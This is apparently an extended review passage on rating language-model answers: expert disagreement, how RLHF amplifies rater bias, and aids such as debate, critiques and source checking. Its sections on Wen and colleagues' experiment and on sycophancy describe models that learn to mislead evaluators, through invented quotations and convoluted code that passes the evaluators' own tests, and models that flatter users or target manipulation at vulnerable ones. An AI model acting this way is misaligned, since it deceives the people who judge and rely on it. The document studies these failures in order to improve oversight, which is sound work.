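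Whose taste matters therefore depends on what the ratings are for. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that college-educated readers resemble the book-buying public more closely than trained writers do. A publisher who wants to predict sales should therefore ask general readers, while the editor of a literary magazine may have good reason to ask writers. In Coyne's terms, each group's ratings are evidence about the preferences of a different community.

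Emotional support doesn't fit neatly into either category. The person who receives a reply knows best whether it made them feel understood. But a comforting reply can still do harm, for instance by confirming a delusion, and the recipient may not notice. Experts may be better judges of that risk, if they can foresee it.

In mental health, even specialists can disagree too much to provide a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health problems. All three used the same detailed guide, with eight factors covering safety and quality. The intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30, and on one factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

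The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

The psychiatrists disagreed partly because some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They might therefore agree more if they compared replies in pairs, but such comparisons wouldn't show which replies are safe enough to release.

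Adding more psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable but wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If the published correlations describe single raters, a panel would need between 10 and 42 psychiatrists, depending on the factor, to reach a reliability of 0.8. Its average could still hide the disagreement. Suppose half the panel gives a reply 5 because it immediately directs the person to a crisis line, while the other half gives it 1 because it cuts the conversation short. The average is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone rates 3. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend preserving such disagreements when training and testing models.

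In such a case, a lay rater who disagrees with one psychiatrist may agree with another, so it makes little sense to call the lay rater wrong. Evidence about outcomes, such as whether people sought help after reading a reply, could settle some of these disputes. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, so professional confidence is a poor substitute for such evidence. Without outcome data, the developer has to decide which clinical approach the model should follow and then choose raters who can apply it.

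But experts who disagree about which of two good reports is better may still be a sound standard for rejecting a bad one. Hwang and colleagues found that their annotators gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs of research reports, counting ties as a separate verdict. Some cared most about relevance and coverage, others about whether the citations supported the claims. Agreement rose to 73% when the comparison was only between a strong system and a weak one.

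## What happens when models are trained on human approval

Rejecting bad answers matters even more when developers train a model on ratings than when they rank finished models, because training changes the model's answers in whatever direction the ratings reward. If raters miss a certain kind of error, the reward model will not learn to penalize it, so training will not discourage it. If raters prefer answers with that error, perhaps because those answers sound more certain, training will make the error more common.

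### How training amplifies a small bias

RLHF usually rewards a model for high-scoring answers but penalises it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this compromise:

share of an answer after training ∝ share before training × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours answers with high rewards. Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses for its ranking. The difference between two answers' rewards is then the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and training multiplies the ratio of the model's probability of giving A to its probability of giving B by 1.5^β.

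In an invented example, 80% of a model's answers are right, 10% are obviously wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. Raters prefer a right answer to an obviously wrong one 95% of the time. The last three columns show the model's answers after training with β = 5, for three groups of raters who differ only in how often they prefer a right answer to a convincing wrong one.

| Type of answer | Before training | Raters prefer the right answer 60% of the time | Raters can't tell them apart | Raters prefer the convincing wrong answer 60% of the time |
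|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 98% | 89% | 51% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 2% | 11% | 49% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training removes most of a model's errors even when raters prefer right answers only slightly, as long as they do so consistently. If raters instead have an equally slight preference for convincing wrong answers, almost half of the model's answers end up wrong.

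If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, training on their approval makes the model more accurate, but all its remaining errors are convincing. Suppose the raters approve 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of obviously wrong ones, and the model's errors are evenly split between the two kinds before training. Training then raises the share of wrong answers that the raters approve from 50% to 90%, even though the model makes fewer errors.

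Real training is less exact, because reward models learn from limited data and the language model never fully reaches the ideal outcome. Training also has little effect on errors the model almost never makes. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is largest when the model starts out about equally likely to give either of the two kinds of answer.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first systematic test of this process with real evaluators. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the automatic score used in training, which imitates human judgements. Training directly raises only this score, so the researchers measured what happened to correctness and human approval.

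In the reading task, Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The answer key came from people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

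For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

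Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the answers to reading questions. They had 3 minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python evaluated the programs. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

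| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, so the extra approval went largely to wrong answers. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

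The wrong answers changed after training. Before it, the reading model's arguments sometimes began in favour of one option and ended in favour of the other. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more believable. An argument about open-access journals included made-up quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason to agree.

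After training, wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

The evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for more than 70% of readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase didn't come from just a few gullible people.

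Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness and had people evaluate 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than when models were trained on an imitation of human verdicts. This suggests that the flawed signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem. Part of the difference in how people read the answers arose because this run rewarded only the chosen answer, so the model had no incentive to argue for it convincingly.

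The researchers tried to detect deception automatically with a probe, a small program that looks for signs of it in a model's internal activity. The probe was not much better than guessing, although the method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

These evaluators were skilled but short of time, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of haste than of lack of skill. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. Novices might be easier to mislead, but their false approval rate might also rise less because it could start higher. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers approved 87% of low-accuracy medical answers from GPT-3.

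### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that faults in the original experiment make its results a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

According to the code, the reading model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only judge how plausible an argument sounded.

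Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, revised the instructions and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The missing text may not have been the only cause of the original result. When the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the original effect entirely to missing information.

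They also did not ask people to judge the new model's answers, so their result shows that a better set-up can make a model more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors became harder to spot. In the invented example, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors also became harder to spot.

The criticism of the programming task is weaker. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for this task, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect.

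The original team replied that they had built flaws into the reward signals on purpose, that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that people with little time can't check a long passage either. The last point is only partly convincing, because their evaluators had three minutes with the passage, while the reward models had no access to it. The paper also called its method standard without mentioning the shortened passages.

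The reading experiment still shows what can happen when a model is trained on approval that has almost no connection with correctness. A careful developer would avoid this for reading comprehension, where raters can see the source, but it is close to what happens when lay raters judge a drug dose or a point of law that they can't check. The programming experiment is better evidence about raters who can check an answer but do so too briefly, although its reward was a rule based on their habits, not a model of their verdicts. Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected set-up or a stronger model.

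### Telling users what they want to hear

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels even when the user is mistaken.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

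Before OpenAI released the update, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' vague impressions were a better guide than the users' approval. But the testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy.

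Experiments confirm that people often like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than non-sycophantic ones.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, and the other three were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

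About 400 people discussed policy questions with one of several versions of a model or received its feedback on their emails. They rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. Training on such ratings would therefore penalise a model that contradicts its users, but might not make the baseline more sycophantic.

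Participants never rated the answers from the accuracy test, so the study does not show that they approved of errors. Questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard often had no wrong answer to approve of. Participants may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner, although it was instructed to remain respectful.

### Agreement in the training data

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the data used to train reward models favour agreement with the user. It analyses three sets of human comparisons: Chatbot Arena votes; HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer supported the user's claim. In validation tests, the grader agreed with human labels on about 92% of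 items.

| Dataset | Raters chose the more agreeable answer | Raters chose the less agreeable answer | Share choosing the more agreeable answer, without equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly. They consider this evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the results varied by dataset. The more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won.

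Even a weak preference can do harm, because training can amplify it. The invented example assumed a preference of 60%, close to the 59% in two of these datasets, but it concerned wrong answers, whereas the 59% includes many cases where the user was right. The main danger is that a reward model learns from these cases that agreeing with the user is good in general, and then rewards agreement with users who are wrong.

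Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so a developer who looked only at the overall tendency would miss the large minority where they rewarded the error.

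The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more candidates, agreement became more common on questions where the reward model had given it higher scores and less common on the others. This supports the idea that the direction of the bias determines what training will amplify. But Shapira and colleagues did not trace the scores to particular raters, so the result doesn't show how much of the bias came from laypeople.

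They suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The large figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write the questions, fits this idea. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the overall preference for agreement was no stronger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. A direct test would have some people rate answers to their own questions and others rate the same answers independently.

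Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. To apply it, the developer needs to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Lay raters who share a false belief can't supply this knowledge, so it would have to come from an answer key or an expert.

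Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the criteria played these values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

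Average approval can also hide harm to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a few ordinary conversations would probably miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't measure how often it does so in practice.

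### Ratings without a settled opinion

All these explanations assume that a rating expresses a judgement, even if the judgement is mistaken. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express one. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from what the wording brings to mind. Raters may do the same when they have to score an answer from 0 to 100.

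Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a very similar request worded differently. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

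These inconsistencies could affect safety decisions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so the researchers argue that inconsistency does more than add random noise.

That conclusion is less certain than the inconsistencies themselves. A person who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room for variation, so the scale may partly explain the link between consistency and severity. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily better than the original. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing such raters or giving them less weight would produce better reward models. They also accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer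 is clearly better than the other.

The effect on training depends on whether raters without an opinion choose at random or follow a surface cue, such as length. Suppose that half the panel is informed and prefers the right answer 80% of the time. If the other half chooses at random, the right answer gets 65% of the votes, so training still favours it, but less strongly. If the other half chooses the longer answer 90% of the time, and the wrong answer is longer, the right answer gets only 45% of the votes, and training will favour the wrong one.

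Repeating some items would reveal people who choose at random, but not people who consistently prefer longer answers. To find the second group, a developer would need to include pairs in which the longer answer is known to be wrong.

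## What helps non-experts find errors

A developer can remove raters who answer at random or always prefer the longer text, but attentive raters also miss errors when they lack the knowledge, evidence or time to find them. Researchers have tried several ways of helping such raters, most of which make some errors easier to find but have no effect on others, or even make them harder to find.

### Pooling raters

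The cheapest aid is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If five raters are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Taking the majority view of several raters corrects individual slips but reinforces mistakes that most people make. If five raters each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three are right add up to 0.17 + 0.36 + 0.31 = 0.84, so the majority is right 84% of the time. But if an error is so persuasive that each rater has only a 30% chance of rejecting it, the majority is right just 16% of the time. With 15 raters, these figures become more extreme, at 95% and 5%.

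Raters make many of the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with about five or six ratings per sentence. Single ratings matched the reference labels from high-quality human raters 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts matched them 80.6% of the time. If every rater had independently had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled most of the people who read them.

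*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis based on thousands of crowdworkers' judgements about whether statements were true, found that these judgements often agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. The workers also improved with experience. Fact-checkers mostly deal with public claims, and laypeople can often find and understand the evidence about them. Pooling laypeople's judgements may help less in subjects where reading the evidence takes training.

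### Sources and time

A lay rater with a reliable answer key only has to compare two texts, as the two data scientists did when they graded answers about fire safety law. Most questions have no answer key, but source material may contain the answer.

Sources help only if the rater has time to read them. On the hardest questions in QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, people with 45 seconds to look at the text got fewer than half right, while people without a time limit got 89% (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). The gap is exaggerated because the test's makers classed questions as hard if hurried readers failed them, but the 89% shows that ordinary readers can answer such questions if they have the text and enough time.

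*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared sources with a model's explanation of them as aids to judging claims. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were false, and the writers of all of them had tried to make them hard to check. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third instead saw ChatGPT explain, based on the same passages, why it considered the claim true or false.

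| What participants saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Participants took about 1 minute per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, participants who read the explanations accepted its verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so these participants would have scored slightly higher by copying every verdict.

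Another group saw the passages and the explanation together, and a further group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides. Both versions made participants less likely to accept ChatGPT's mistakes, but neither group was more accurate overall than the people who read only the passages.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more accurate fact-checking model. They focused on 280 sentences where the model was unsure and only 60.5% of its verdicts were right. Crowdworkers who searched the web on their own were right 69.3% of the time, and those who also saw the model's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time. The quotations raised accuracy where the model's verdict, which the workers did not see, was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

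Other crowdworkers saw the model's reasoning and verdict as well. They did even better when the model was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore show raters the evidence a model found but hide its conclusion.

Even this advice depends on the raters' experience. In a later round, after the same pool of crowdworkers had practised more, their unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy.

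### Rating instructions

Raters might also do better if they focused on one claim at a time. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this with expert raters in *CQA-EVAL*. Six physicians judged answers to 100 questions from patients. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The raters judged some answers as a whole, and in others they rated up to six sentences individually. The table shows how well they agreed with one another, measured by a version of kappa.

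| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can often check a fact within one sentence, but has to read the whole answer to judge its relevance. For risks, the improvement from rating sentences almost disappeared (0.27) when the researchers combined the ratings into one verdict per answer. Rating sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of six, so a developer could save about half of the 460 seconds by having only three sentences rated.

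The rise in agreement on correctness may be partly due to the measure, Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories instead of from how often raters use each one. If two physicians each call a random 95% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect, without reading them, they will agree on 90.5% of sentences. With three categories, Randolph's kappa will then be 0.86. A single sentence is more likely to be free of errors than a whole answer, so this probably raised kappa more for the sentence ratings.

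The study also leaves open whether detailed instructions help lay raters. Its raters were physicians, who already knew the medicine, and they had a codebook with definitions and examples in both versions of the task, so the experiment doesn't compare detailed instructions with vague ones. Hosking and colleagues suspected that a lay rater's overall impression of an answer affects how they judge each fact, and reading sentence by sentence might prevent this. But instructions can't give a lay rater the knowledge to judge whether a dose is right, and checking each sentence won't reveal that a warning is missing. Researchers could ask lay raters to judge the same 300 answers in both versions of the task and compare their false approval rates, using the physicians' verdicts as the reference standard.

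### Critiques written by models

A model can also point out possible faults in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticise.

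Critics also raise false alarms. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle errors into code written by ChatGPT and rated models' critiques of it. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but contained more invented errors and trivial complaints.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 16 of those and to 24 of the 80 right ones. A rater who believes every objection will approve only 4 of the 20 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 20%, but will also reject 24 right ones. To do better, the rater has to judge whether each objection is correct. A lay rater can do this if the critic supplies something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. It is much harder if the critic only states that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy.

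The best figures on this problem come from AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model defended its solution either unopposed or alongside a critic that could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairs of models, the critic lowered the judge's false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as without the critic. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

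In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was about as bad as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. A developer could still test both conditions on human raters before paying for critiques.

### Debate and single advisers

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do decides who is right. Researchers hope it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge can question the adviser.

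Michael and colleagues tested this with questions about long science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters and advisers were either people, mostly students from a university debating team, or GPT-4. They had the story and could show short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with GPT-4 Turbo and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer from two options.

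| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate had no advantage with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 as sole adviser defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. An opposing debater is therefore more useful when the adviser is good at deceiving. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them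 less accurate.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. The judge missed a clear argument in 38% and stopped after one round in 25%. Some mistakes had several causes. Requiring judges to hear at least two rounds would prevent some of these mistakes.

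These results depend on the judges seeing genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not disprove it. The judges were also non-experts only because they did not have the story's text. A lay rater who can understand a quotation from a story may not understand one from a pharmacology textbook.

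*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only AI judges but covered nine kinds of task, including mathematics and science. Debate helped the judges more than a single adviser did on all nine. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did about as well answering alone as they did with a debate. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that choice in a debate, judges rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

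Later experiments did not hide a text from the human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate and less often after hearing a single adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were correct 78.5% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people who already held an opinion on an obscure scientific topic. Participants were recruited so that about half began with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from one side.

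This is weaker support for debate than it seems. The debate group's accuracy started below 50%, so it would have risen even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing. After the sessions, the two groups differed by nine percentage points, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not quite significant.

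Carro and colleagues also combined the human judges' verdicts. The majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Single judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only about one percentage point. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not help. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

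### Confirmation bias

Advisers in experiments are wrong half the time, but in practice raters usually judge a model they know to be mostly right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments under this more realistic condition, using a model whose answers were right 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model before choosing between two answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half was not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

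The second experiment gave people much more time. The 106 participants were freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a model-written list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the model's suggestions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

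Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a rater who confirms several of them may trust the conclusion more without checking the step that is wrong.

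Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all 106. The group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps, but its results did not suggest that seeing the answer helps either. A cautious developer could have raters research a question and record their own conclusion before they see the model's answer.

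### Many small checks

Raters also make mistakes in carrying out checks that are sound. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse these mistakes mathematically in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their scheme, a person asks a model for details and checks them one at a time, accepting the claim after enough checks succeed and rejecting it as soon as one fails. For example, an organiser can check a conference schedule against requirements picked at random.

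Each extra check gives the rater another chance to expose a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim. The rater then needs 29 checks to keep the chance of accepting it below 5% (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If each check also has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, the rater will accept a true claim only 56% of the time after 29 checks (0.98²⁹). If each check instead has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, five checks are enough, and the rater will accept a true claim 90% of the time.

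A few informative checks are therefore better than many weak ones. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one if splitting the task makes each part easy enough. They tested no human raters, so they are assuming how much easier small checks are. In an earlier experiment they cite, each person judged one step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

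### Dividing the work

No aid makes lay raters reliable on every error, so a developer has to decide which answers need an expert. Jain and colleagues divided work in a similar way between a crowd and a fact-checking model. They accepted the model's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This combination was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for the crowd alone. When the crowd also saw the quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

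Lay raters can judge tone, clarity and any facts they can check against a source they understand. Experts can judge doses, legal deadlines and other matters that take training to check. For answers in between, a developer could ask an expert when lay raters disagree or feel unsure. How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the task. Khan and colleagues' debate judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those, whereas the programmers who judged assertions were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

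Disagreement and doubt can't reveal errors that lay raters confidently approve together. To find those, experts have to check a random sample of the approved answers too. Sampling approved and rejected answers separately makes good use of the experts' time, but the developer then has to weight the results:

wrong and approved = number approved × share of the approved sample that is wrong

wrong and rejected = number rejected × share of the rejected sample that is wrong

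false approval rate = wrong and approved / (wrong and approved + wrong and rejected)

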